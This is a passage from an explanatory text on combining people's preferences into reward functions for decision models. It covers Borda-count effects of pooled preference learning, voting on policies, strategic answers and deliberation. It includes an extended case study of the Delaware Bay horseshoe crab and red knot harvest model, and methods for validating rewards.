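People could also combine their preferred policies. Averaging the actions is risky because if the fish need one large spring flood and the farmers want none, a flood of half the size may help nobody. Voting on whole policies avoids this and doesn't require anyone to compare utilities between people, but a model may have far too many policies for people to rank.

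### A reward fitted to everyone's answers

Programs that learn a reward from comparisons often pool people's answers without an explicit rule for combining their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled answers implicitly ranks options by their *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. Giving an option one point for each option a person ranks below it, then adding the points across people, produces the same order.

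The proof assumes that every option can have its own score and that the survey covers all pairs equally. The best-fitting model then predicts an overall win rate for each option that equals its actual win rate. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so an option that won more often must have a higher score.

Suppose 60 per cent of a town prefers A to B. The survey also includes C, which is the same as B but with one day less on the lake. The people who prefer A to B rank the options A, B, C, and the rest rank them B, C, A.

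| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against the copy | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Copy of B | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.2 |

The fitted reward ranks B first, although most people prefer A to both of the others. If the analyst removes the copy, A wins by 60 to 40. The rule therefore fails Arrow's independence condition, because including an option that nobody would choose changes the order of the other two. It can also reject an option that beats every rival in a majority vote, as it does with A here.

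Near-copies are a particular danger for learned rewards. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many versions of the same answer. A river simulator could just as easily produce many similar runs. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to options with many close alternatives, but somebody has to define which options count as similar.

A model that must score options by a weighted sum of features can fail an even weaker test. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that it sometimes ranks one option above another even when everyone prefers the second. The model has only a few weights to fit all the answers, so fitting other comparisons better can mean getting the unanimous one wrong.

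Combined preferences can also form a cycle, which no reward can fit exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three options, where two-thirds of the answers for each pair favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two options' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other, here log 2. The three differences around the cycle must add up to 0, but matching the answers would require them to add up to 3 log 2. The best-fitting reward gives all three options the same score, which hides the disagreement.

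Pooling people's answers also loses the strength of their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A chatbot trained on the pooled reward leaves the subject out, although the information would help a minority greatly and inconvenience the others only slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average utility from such data, however many answers are collected.

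An agency can avoid part of this loss by recording who gave each answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, an agency that collects only one comparison per person can't tell a town of indifferent people from one split between two camps with strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons from each person can reveal the mix of preferences under some conditions. The agency can then fit a reward for each group and choose openly how to combine them.

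Even without a record of who made each judgement, a program can look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of scores to each option instead of a single score. They tested this on chatbot answers that some people had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores when the two sets of judgements were analysed separately, but only 53 per cent when they were combined. An analyst could take this drop as a sign that people were judging by different standards.

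Some newer methods don't use a single reward. A *maximal lottery* picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it in an average majority vote. It picks A in the example with the copy and gives each option a one-in-three chance in the cycle. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each person makes one comparison and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, this approach has the smallest possible worst-case loss of average utility. They also describe systems that keep several rewards or adapt to each user. Adapting to each user is possible for a chatbot, which can give people different answers, but not when everyone shares one decision, such as how much water a dam releases.

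### Voting on policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) make it possible to vote on policies without ranking them one by one. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible lists of frequencies form a geometric shape, and a program can estimate the share of the shape's volume that a person likes less than a given policy. A policy that the angler prefers to 80 per cent of the volume scores 0.8 for the angler. Doubling the angler's rewards wouldn't change that score.

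Several voting rules then become usable. A Borda count picks the policy with the highest total of these shares. A veto rule lets each of n people in turn remove about 1/n of the volume, starting with the policies they like least, and then picks from what remains. The *max-quantile* rule picks the policy whose lowest share is highest.

The max-quantile rule guarantees that everyone prefers the chosen policy to at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the volume. By a theorem in geometry, any flat cut through a convex shape's centre of gravity leaves at least that share on each side, so the policy at the centre already meets the guarantee for everyone. No higher guarantee holds for every problem, but many problems allow a much better result.

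If the town may use any lottery over A, B and C, the max-quantile rule chooses A with a probability of 0.47 and C with a probability of 0.53. Both residents prefer this lottery to 69 per cent of the possible lotteries. The angler prefers B to only 8 per cent of them, and the farmer prefers it to 29 per cent. Neither resident values B much, even though it looks like a compromise when people compare fish and dollars.

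Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on simulated inspections of five warehouses. An inspector could check only one warehouse at a time, and the simulated people cared about different ones. In one version, five people each cared about a single warehouse. In the other, ten people each cared about a random selection of warehouses. The scores in the next table are rescaled. A lower Gini index means a more equal result, and higher Nash welfare is better.

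| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum did badly partly because of the test's design. The researchers gave each person's penalties a random scale, added them up without rescaling them, and then judged the results on rescaled scores. A sum of rescaled scores would have been harder to beat. Still, the test shows that adding up rewards inferred from behaviour can give poor results, because their scale is arbitrary.

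Measuring preferences by volume has a weakness like the one with near-copies. If a modeller lists the same water release as two separate actions, policies that use it take up a different share of the volume, which can change everyone's scores.

### Strategic answers and missing people

People who know the rule may have a reason to misstate their preferences. When the town adds up the original scores, it chooses C if everyone answers honestly. If the angler claims to care only about fish, the totals become 1.30 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.84 for C, so A wins. If the farmer responds by claiming to care only about income, A and C tie at 1.10, and lake access no longer counts, although both of them care about it.

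Rescaling stops people from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but they can still gain it by lying about the order of their preferences. In the example with the copy of B, the 60 per cent who favour A could claim to prefer the copy to B. B's average would fall from 70 to 40 per cent, the copy's would rise to 50, and A would win with 60. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may have any ranking and at least three options can win, every rule that doesn't use chance either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards a false answer.

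An incentive to lie doesn't mean that many people will, because lying effectively takes some knowledge of other people's answers. Residents filling in a form at home may not have that knowledge, but organised groups are more likely to. One precaution is to report the best policy for each group separately, as the analysts at Glen Canyon did, so that an exaggerated answer changes only the results for the respondent's own group.

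Deciding whom to ask can matter more than the formula. With the original scores, the sum selects A if the survey includes more than twice as many people like the angler as people like the farmer, and C if the ratio is lower. A survey at the boat ramp and one at the grain store could lead to opposite policies, even if everyone answered honestly. The company in the Pell Grant example made the same error when it asked its customers, who were richer than the students who most needed advice.

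At Glen Canyon, where organisations rather than individuals were invited to give weights, averaging those weights would have given each organisation the same influence, however many people it represented and however much they stood to lose. An agency can instead draw a random sample of residents, add more people from small groups that the decision affects strongly, and publish the results for each group. It also has to say how much each group counts, since a larger sample from one group should not by itself give that group more influence.

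### Deliberation

A group can also try to reduce its disagreement by talking before applying a formula, as Bell's ecologists did. Discussion can reveal that people disagree about facts, such as how many fish a dry year would kill. No rule for combining values can settle that kind of disagreement.

The best-known evidence comes from *deliberative polls*, which survey a sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefings and discuss them in small groups. Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's rankings moved closer to a common line after discussion, especially on issues that had received little public attention. Participants still wanted different things but agreed more on which options lay between which others. This agreement makes majority cycles less likely, as with policy B. A dispute like the one at Glen Canyon, where organisations have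 argued for decades, is probably a harder case.

Language models may be able to help draft compromises for residents to criticise. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trained a model by having two copies of it bargain in roles with opposing aims, such as cutting costs and raising quality. Another language model judged whether they had reached a concrete agreement and scored the result. The trained model became much better at resolving such conflicts, but other AI systems did the judging, and each role's aims never changed. The model's agreements are no evidence of what residents would accept.

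Confident speakers can dominate meetings, and people with jobs or small children may not attend. Collecting weights privately before and after the discussion shows whether people changed their minds and in which direction. The discussion may also produce an option with broader support, like alternative D at Glen Canyon. If the angler and the farmer can't find such a policy, the town still needs a rule for combining their preferences, and it should choose one before anyone calculates which policy the rule favours.

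## A full case: horseshoe crabs and red knots in Delaware Bay

Every spring, horseshoe crabs come ashore in Delaware Bay, on the Atlantic coast of the United States, to lay eggs in the sand. Red knots, shorebirds that breed in the Arctic, stop at the bay in May and feed on the eggs. Fishers catch the crabs as bait for eels and whelks. They value females more than males because females are larger and make better bait, but females also carry the eggs that the birds need. The US government listed the red knot as a threatened species in 2014.

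The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), through which the coastal states manage their shared fisheries, limits the bait catch. Since 2013 its Horseshoe Crab Management Board has received yearly advice from a decision model called the Adaptive Resource Management (ARM) Framework. The model's state is the number of crabs and birds, and its action is the number of male and female crabs from Delaware Bay that fishers may take. Companies also collect crabs for their blood, which they use to test drugs for bacterial toxins. The modellers assume that 15 per cent of these crabs die afterwards. The current model counts these deaths but has no action that could reduce them.

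### Birds as a condition on the catch

The first version of the model, from 2009, chose between five fixed packages of male and female harvest. Its reward came only from the harvest. However, according to the peer reviewers in ASMFC's *2021 Revision to the Adaptive Resource Management Framework and Peer Review Report* (2022), female harvest had no value if the model predicted fewer than 81,900 red knots or fewer than 11.2 million crabs. While this version was in use, the harvest limit stayed at 500,000 males and no females.

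John Clark, who then represented Delaware on the Board, later recalled that even the old model had eventually produced a recommendation for a small female harvest. With only about 46,000 birds at the bay, this could have happened only if passing one of the two thresholds was enough. The rule may therefore have been looser than the reviewers described.

The condition was a hard limit, so a difference of one bird could determine whether 200,000 female crabs had any value. Extra birds raised the reward only if they helped to meet the condition for counting the female harvest.

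### A reward with two parts

By 2021 the model's software no longer ran on current computers, so a working group rebuilt the model and changed the reward at the same time. The new yearly reward is

R = H + B + HB

H is the value of the catch divided by the value of the largest catch the model may recommend, which is 500,000 males and 210,000 females. A female counts as two males, so the largest catch is worth 920,000 males. A catch of 500,000 males and no females has an H of 500,000 ÷ 920,000, or 0.54.

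B is the value of the number of birds. It is 0 for populations up to 73,710, which is 90 per cent of the old threshold of 81,900. It then rises linearly to 1 at 81,900 and stays at 1 above that.

If the catch is at its maximum and B is 0, the reward is 1. If both scores are 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. If both are 1, it is 3. The product HB rewards doing well on both objectives at once, and a little algebra shows how. Since (1 + H)(1 + B) = 1 + H + B + HB,

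R = (1 + H)(1 + B) − 1

This is the multiplicative form from the section on utility functions. Dividing R by 3 gives each objective a weight of 1/3 and makes K equal to 3. Because K is positive, harvest and birds are complements, which affects how the model ranks gambles.

| Prospect, written as (H, B) | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) for certain | 1.25 |
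| Even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 |

The gamble in which harvest and birds succeed or fail together scores higher in the model, even against a guaranteed middling result. The model adds up yearly rewards, so fifty excellent years and fifty disastrous ones also score higher than a century of steady, moderate results. Someone who mainly wants to avoid ever losing both the fishery and the birds would reverse these rankings.

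The working group defended the new reward by arguing that it can't be gained from one species alone. This is true only of the maximum reward, because a full catch with B at 0 still yields 1. Each extra point of H adds 1 + B to the reward. The value of harvest therefore doubles when the birds reach their target, but it never falls to zero, whereas the value of female harvest did under the 2009 rule.

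Wendy Walsh of the US Fish and Wildlife Service, a member of the working group, argued in a minority opinion that the new bird curve did not reflect what stakeholders had wanted in 2009 and would let female harvest resume immediately. The peer reviewers preferred a gradual curve to a sharp edge and did not think the curve alone would have that effect. They attributed the change to the reward, which allows female harvest even when B is 0. They also noted that these functions are value judgments and that the working group had not been able to convene stakeholders from every interest. They still judged the model suitable for giving advice, but urged the group to consider whether the reward represented the values people had expressed in 2009.

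### From the reward to a yearly catch

The old software worked with a short list of harvest packages. The new model can advise any number of crabs up to the maximum, so it uses *approximate dynamic programming*, which searches for a good policy of a chosen form instead of solving for the best action in every possible state. The method resembles the one that water engineers used on the Nile:

1. Choose the numbers that fix the shapes of two S-shaped policy functions. One sets the male catch from the number of male crabs, and the other sets the female catch from the numbers of female crabs and birds.
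2. Simulate both species for 100 years under these functions, many times over, with random variation in survival and in the number of new adults.
3. Add up the rewards in each simulation and average the totals.
4. Adjust the shapes and repeat, looking for the highest average.

Each autumn, staff enter the latest population estimates into the finished functions. If the resulting catch is below the maximum, they round it down to the nearest 25,000 crabs to protect confidential data supplied by the blood-testing companies. ASMFC's *Delaware Bay Horseshoe Crab Harvest Recommendation for 2026* (2025) gives 2024 estimates of 19.4 million mature female crabs and 46,127 red knots. The recommended catch based on these figures was 500,000 males and 175,000 females, or about 0.9 per cent of the females.

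With 46,127 birds, B is 0 and this year's reward is just H. A larger bird population could raise B in later years, but in the simulations the number of crabs depended much more on how many young crabs reached maturity than on the harvest. Sparing females therefore does little to raise B in future, while catching them adds to H immediately.

A lower population forecast can also lead to a larger recommended catch. The peer reviewers asked the modellers to estimate the supply of young crabs from all the data since 2003, instead of only the good years after 2012. This lowered the median forecast for a century ahead from 12.3 million to 7.3 million female crabs, and from 128,400 to 100,500 birds. The catch that the model would have recommended for 2019 rose from 138,243 to 144,803 females, although the modellers had expected more cautious recommendations. The new policy function was flatter, so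 it was unlikely ever to produce the maximum catch, but it allowed a moderate female catch even when crabs and birds were scarce.

### Why the Board has refused

The Board accepted the new model in January 2022, but since that November it has refused every female harvest the model advised. ASMFC's *Proceedings of the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission Horseshoe Crab Management Board* (2026) records the most recent debate, from October 2025. Clark proposed a limit of 500,000 males and no females for 2026 and 2027. He said the Board had refused female harvest because some groups, particularly those concerned with red knots, were very alarmed by the idea, and that two more years would give those groups time to have their concerns built into the model.

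Clark called the model excellent, peer-reviewed science and said that fishers had made sacrifices for many years to let the crabs recover. When Matthew Gates of Connecticut proposed adding 2028, Clark replied that fishers would take a third year as a sign that the Board was putting off the issue. The amendment failed by 4 votes to 10, and the two-year limit then passed without opposition. Joe Cimino of New Jersey, which bans the bait harvest altogether, supported the shorter period because he did not want to abandon the best available science. He added that he was not promising to vote for female harvest later.

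ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Board Sets Male-Only Bait Harvest Specifications for Horseshoe Crabs* describes the decision as a conservative measure during the consultation. The Board let Maryland and Virginia harvest two extra males for each female they could no longer take.

As with the dam manager's records, more than one motive could explain these votes. The Board may value female crabs in the water far more than the model's reward implies, or it may accept the reward but doubt the forecasts. The recorded debate suggests that Clark, at least, mainly wanted public consent first.

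Conservation groups opposed the two-year limit for the opposite reason. In a statement published by Defenders of Wildlife, they called the model flawed and said it greatly understates how much red knots rely on the crabs. Jane Davenport, a lawyer for Defenders of Wildlife, also argued that the crabs matter to fish, sea turtles and many other shorebirds, according to SeafoodSource's *ASMFC bans female horseshoe crab bait harvest in Delaware Bay*. The reward includes none of these other species.

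The model's defenders point to the crabs' recovery. The estimated number of females rose from about 5 million in 2011 to 19.4 million in 2024, while the number of red knots held steady. This is good evidence that the crabs can recover alongside a catch of males, but weaker evidence for allowing a female catch, because the limits permitted only males during the recovery.

In the model, refusing to allow a catch of 175,000 females lowers H from 0.92 to 0.54. The real loss to fishers has probably been smaller, because demand for bait has fallen and since about 2020 they have caught far fewer crabs than the limits allow. The model assigns value to the permitted catch whether or not there is demand for it.

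### Asking people again

A stakeholder workshop in July 2024 recommended revising the reward and the other functions that represent values. ASMFC hired Compass Resource Management, a Canadian firm, to run the process, and the firm's *Delaware Bay Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management Framework Stakeholder Engagement Final Report* (2026) gives the results. Fourteen representatives took part: three bait fishers, two bait dealers, two people from the blood-testing industry and seven from conservation groups. After interviews and two online teaching sessions, they met for two days in Ocean City, Maryland, in January 2026. They answered each question individually, saw everyone's answers and discussed the differences, and could then revise their own answers.

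In the first exercise, participants estimated how many males would be worth as much as one female in the bait market over the next five years. The five fishers and dealers answered between about 2 and 3, with a median of 2.65. They explained that one female can bait several traps and that eels and whelks respond better to female bait. The two blood-testing representatives answered 1, because they get equally valuable blood from both sexes. Everybody agreed to use 2.65, since H measures only the value of bait.

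The new ratio lowers the H of a male-only catch from 0.54 to 0.47, so the model will penalise excluding females more heavily. The ratio also suggests that two extra males don't fully compensate a fisher for one lost female.

In the second exercise, seven conservation representatives rated their satisfaction, from 0 to 100, with red knot populations ranging from zero to 152,900, the highest published estimate. They first rated the numbers in general terms and then as results for 2050, compared with the 40,000 to 50,000 birds of recent years. They thought the second version captured their values better, especially their wish to avoid any decline. The modellers took the median rating at five population sizes and joined the points to make a new curve, which is steeper below today's population than above it.

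This corrects a serious fault in the old curve, which scored both 46,000 birds and 20,000 birds at 0. Suppose the new curve gives today's population 0.4 and half that population 0.1. With H at 0.5, losing half the birds would cut the yearly reward from 1.1 to 0.65. Under the old curve, the reward would have been 0.5 in both cases.

Basing a yearly reward on these questions has two weaknesses. First, people rated definite outcomes, but the model uses the scores to rank gambles. Second, a low rating for a small population in 2050 may also reflect fear of what would happen afterwards, so the model could count the same loss twice, as in Bell's forest study.

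More seriously, neither exercise asked anyone how much harvest they would give up for more birds. Fishers and dealers valued the crabs, conservationists valued the birds, and the reward still gives the two scores equal weight. If the new curve reaches 1 only near 152,900 birds, a full harvest now counts as much as a recovery to that number, rather than to the old 81,900. Some participants proposed giving the birds more weight. The facilitators asked whether everyone could agree to this, and whether they would then accept the model's advice even if it still included female harvest. Most participants were eventually satisfied with the existing reward.

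Others wanted to add habitat, other shorebirds or the number of female crabs left uncaught to the reward. ASMFC's technical committees reply in *Committee Recommendations on Utility, Reward, and Harvest Policy Functions* (2026) that new factors would need more data, more modelling and another peer review. This is a fair objection to adding habitat or other birds, but a weak one to adding uncaught females, because the model already estimates and predicts their number. The harder question about females is whether people value them for their own sake or for the eggs that feed red knots, which the reward already covers. If people value the eggs as food for fish, fish are the missing objective and the crabs would be a proxy for them.

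### The threshold and the polls

Participants also wanted the model to stop the female harvest if crabs became scarce. The model's S-shaped functions never quite reach zero, and the flat slope allowed a moderate catch even at low numbers. The participants did not name a limit, so the technical committees asked their own members for one. The members saw reference points ranging from the lowest estimate on record (3.77 million females in 2006) to the highest (20.65 million in 2023). Their median answer was 7 million females.

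According to the population estimates in the 2021 revision, this rule would have banned female harvest in every year from 2003 to 2012 and in none from 2013 to 2019. Two participants at first opposed the figure as too low, because the population would have to fall by 63 per cent before the rule took effect. They also worried about errors in the estimates. The 2024 estimate of 19.4 million had a 95 per cent range from 13.8 to 27.2 million. With the same proportional error, an estimate of 7 million would have a range from 5 to nearly 10 million crabs.

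The population is more likely to reach the threshold than it appears from the current numbers. In their list, the committees put the expected long-run population at 7.8 million females even without a bait harvest. If that forecast is right, the rule could apply often.

At a final meeting in April 2026, participants could endorse each proposal, accept it as something they could live with, or oppose it.

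| Proposal | Endorse | Accept | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward as it is | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Use the new bird curve | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Stop female harvest below 7 million females, for now | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Follow the model's advice even if it allows female harvest | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The person who opposed the reward wanted a term for crab numbers or more weight on ecological results. At least two of those who accepted the threshold did so only as a temporary measure. The last row shows that people can agree on the parts of a model without agreeing to follow it. Compass didn't report which groups the three opponents came from, and none of them explained their vote. Only 8 to 11 people answered each question, so the polls show where objections remain but can't measure opinion around the bay.

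### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

The most important factual dispute is how strongly red knots depend on the number of crabs. The model's bird data show that red knots survive better when there are more female crabs, but show no clear effect on the number of new adult birds. Since 2011 the number of female crabs has more than tripled without a matching rise in red knots. This is consistent with the view that food no longer limits the birds, but also with the view that too few of the extra eggs are reaching them.

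Counts of eggs on the beaches might help settle the question. The modellers left them out, arguing that changes in the beaches and in the timing of surveys make the counts hard to compare. The peer reviewers accepted this but recommended more research on eggs and bird survival. They also suggested calculating how much resolving the uncertainties about the birds would improve the harvest decisions, as analysts did for Glen Canyon.

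The crab estimates involve a judgment too. Between 2019 and 2023, one of the main surveys found very few newly mature females, and in one year none. Staff concluded that the survey crews had probably misclassified them as immature, and replaced the figures with estimates based on the number of newly mature males a year earlier, which had tracked the number of females well from 2002 to 2018. New survey results can test this explanation, and the first counts after the crews corrected their method were closer to normal.

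Even if everyone trusted these figures, people would still disagree about how much harvest to give up for more birds, whether a crab has value apart from its uses, and whether female harvest is ever acceptable. In a workshop exercise, everyone had to argue both sides of that last question. Arguments for a female harvest included the income of fishing families and the work of throwing females back at sea. Arguments against it included caution in the face of climate change and the value of the eggs to fish. One argument for allowing female harvest, that a ban pushes the catch to other regions, is a factual claim. Some states share that concern because Connecticut has banned hand harvest and New York is phasing out its harvest by 2029.

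Setting the 7 million threshold involved both kinds of question. Biologists can estimate the population at which fewer young crabs will survive, but how far above that level to stop fishing depends on how much risk people will accept. The technical committees answered both questions, and the stakeholders only reviewed the result.

According to slides from ASMFC (2026), the consultation deliberately excluded the population science and the model's basic structure. This kept the workshop focused on values, but it meant the process could not satisfy participants who rejected the advice because they distrusted the science. Compass recommended a separate working session on the egg data and another on how the model handles uncertainty.

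The Board considered the results on 5 May 2026. ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Management Board Spring Meeting Materials* (2026) listed an option to start the formal process of adopting the changes, but the meeting summary from ASMFC (2026) records no motion. The Board instead told the modellers to build the new functions, test them against the existing model and report back at its next meeting. The changes therefore remained proposals, and the limit of 500,000 males and no females for 2026 and 2027 stayed in place.

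It is hard to predict whether the new functions will lead to a smaller recommended female catch. Raising the value of a female to 2.65 males favours a larger catch, and the threshold does not directly restrict the catch while there are 19 million females. The new bird curve favours a smaller catch by penalising any decline in the birds, but if it gives today's population a score above 0, it also favours a larger one, because each crab caught then adds more to the product HB.

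## Checking a reward before and after it is used

The Delaware Bay modellers have to test their new reward before the Board decides whether to adopt it. Running the model with the old and new rewards will show how the recommended catch changes, but not which reward better represents what people want. Judging that requires checks that a bad reward could fail, and few designers carry them out. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards. The closest it found was a set of eight manual checks by Knox and colleagues, some of which are impractical in complex settings.

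### Rankings that nobody used to build the reward

The most direct check is to have people rank several complete histories of the river and compare their order with the order of the returns. The histories must be new, because a formula fitted to a set of answers will usually reproduce those answers. Bell's formula for profit and unemployment matched all 11 of Clark's rankings but scored a very high profit as a disaster.

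Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score. The analyst counts the pairs of histories that the person and the reward put in the same order, P, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, Q. If there are no ties,

agreement = (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q)

The score is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The resident with the bent curve ranks the dam's policies B, A, D, C, while a reward with straight curves and the same weights ranks them A, B, C, D. The two rankings order four of the six pairs of policies the same way and two differently (A and B, C and D), so the score is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33.

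A reward can score high despite a serious error, because every pair counts the same. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10 per cent chance of crashing averages 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked, but they agree with the reward on the other five pairs, so it scores 0.67. The analyst should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

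It is not clear how many histories are enough. In a toy world with a hungry, thirsty creature, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 histories closely tracked scores from 1,200. In a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the score predicted later preferences between the trained drivers clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. Ranking 12 histories settles 66 pairs, so the two results are closer than they look. Variety also matters, because a set of ordinary years can't show how the reward treats a drought.

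The score seems to help designers. Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners an expert's rankings, then had them choose between pairs of rewards on the expert's behalf. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93 per cent when they saw the score. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Six of them saw the score, and landers trained on their rewards reached the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Tuning was also still tedious, taking 44 adjustments on average with the score and 50 without.

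Once a designer has tuned the weights to raise the score on a set of comparisons, those comparisons no longer count as unseen, and the agency needs new ones. The agency should also ask some questions twice. A resident who reverses one answer in ten has an agreement of 0.8 with their own earlier answers, so a reward that scores about 0.8 may be close to the highest score possible with those answers.

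### The prices a reward implies

Rankings test a reward only on the cases people see. An analyst can also work out the exchange rates it implies across the whole range and ask whether people accept them. A small gain in an attribute raises the score by the weight times the slope of the value curve, so

value of one fish in dollars = (weight on fish × slope for fish) ÷ (weight on income × slope for income)

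With straight curves, the resident's weights made 3,000 fish worth $1 million a year, or $333 each, at every level. The bent curve gives very different prices.

| Adult fish | Added to the score by 1,000 more fish | Farm income of equal value, per fish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 0.0025 | $167 |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 0.0133 | $889 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 0.0010 | $67 |

The resident would probably accept the high price in the middle, which represents the fear of a collapse. The price in the first row is more surprising, because the model would sacrifice the last 20 thousand fish for anything over $3.3 million a year. This makes sense if such a small population is doomed anyway. If it isn't, the resident drew the bottom of the curve carelessly, and the mistake would matter most in a bad drought.

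The same calculation works for the Delaware Bay reward of 2021. When the catch is all male and the bird score is 0.5, one more red knot adds as much to that year's reward as catching 58 more female crabs. Below 73,710 birds, an extra bird adds nothing. The workshop participants could have accepted or rejected figures like these.

To check how a reward handles risk, the analyst can find the gamble that has the same expected reward as a safe choice. In the driving example, if p is the chance of a safe drive, driving and staying parked are equal when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward when fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

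Knox and colleagues ran this check on driving rewards from nine publications, all from 2021 or earlier, that gave enough detail. In seven, a car that crashed halfway to its destination earned a higher return than one that stayed parked, so the reward favoured driving at any risk of crashing. For the other two, the researchers calculated the kilometres per collision at which driving and staying parked earned the same return. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

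A designer might defend a low penalty by arguing that a program trained with a high one learns to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down the true penalty separately, training with a lower one at first, and raising it to the true value as the driving improves.

### Changing the weights and curves

People can't state weights exactly, so the analyst should find out how far the weights can move before the recommendation changes. Let w be the weight on fish in the dam example, and split the rest three to two between farm income and lake access. With straight curves, the scores are

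A: 0.9w + (1 − w)(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.9w + 0.28(1 − w)

C: 0.2w + (1 − w)(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.2w + 0.74(1 − w)

A and C tie when 0.7w = 0.46(1 − w), so w = 0.46 ÷ 1.16, or about 0.40. The model recommends A above that weight and C below it. The resident's stated weight of 0.5 is fairly close to the tie, given how much the answers can change with the form of the question.

The distance to the tie doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the resident's real weight is 0.45, but a rough method gives 0.35 and the model recommends C. By the resident's own values, choosing C over A is as bad as losing $3.8 million a year of farm income. If the real weight were 0.41, the loss would be only $0.9 million. A person whose weight is near the tie loses little from the wrong choice, but other people may lose a great deal because A and C differ by 70 thousand fish and $14 million.

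The analyst should vary the curves as well as the weights, because B never wins with straight curves, whatever the weights. The next table shows how high the resident must score 50 thousand fish for B to win, with the rest of the bent curve drawn in the same way.

| Weight on fish | Lowest score for 50 thousand fish at which B wins | Recommendation below that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | C |
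| 0.4 | 0.66 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | A |

The resident's score of 0.9 is high enough in every row, so B is a fairly safe recommendation for this resident, provided the bend is real. The discount factor is worth checking in the same way, because it can change a plan for slow-growing trees more than any weight does.

### An unknown tipping point

The facts can be as uncertain as the weights. Under *deep uncertainty*, planners can't agree on the probabilities, so they have no single average to maximise. The standard example is an imaginary town beside a shallow lake. Farming and industry bring the town money but put phosphorus into the water, and too much phosphorus turns the lake murky and choked with algae. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026), one of many studies to use the example, gives the equation.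 With the usual settings, if X is this year's phosphorus,

next year's phosphorus = X + town's pollution + natural inflow + X² ÷ (1 + X²) − 0.42X

The fraction is the phosphorus that returns from the lake bed, and the last term is what the lake removes. At X = 0.4, the lake removes 0.17 and gets back 0.14, so it slowly clears. At X = 0.7, it removes 0.29 and gets back 0.33. The two are equal at about 0.54. Above that level, phosphorus keeps rising to about 1.8 even if the town stops polluting.

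In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) looked for 100-year pollution plans for this lake. They used five objectives: the town's total discounted utility, the utility of people living now, the utility of future people, low phosphorus, and reliability in staying below the tipping point. One plan maximised total utility as if the natural inflow never varied. Another maximised expected utility under a single probability distribution for the inflow. A search over all five objectives gave 399 more plans.

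When the inflow varied according to that distribution, the plan that had ignored variation scored 11 per cent for reliability, and the expected-utility plan scored 98 per cent. The researchers then tested the plans under nine distributions, with 10,000 scenarios for each. Of these 90,000 scenarios, the expected-utility plan tipped the lake within 20 years in all 30,000 with the highest average inflow. A compromise plan, chosen to make its worst result on any objective as good as possible, tipped the lake in 2 scenarios. However, its expected utility under the original distribution was 62 per cent of the range across the plans, compared with 104 per cent for the expected-utility plan.

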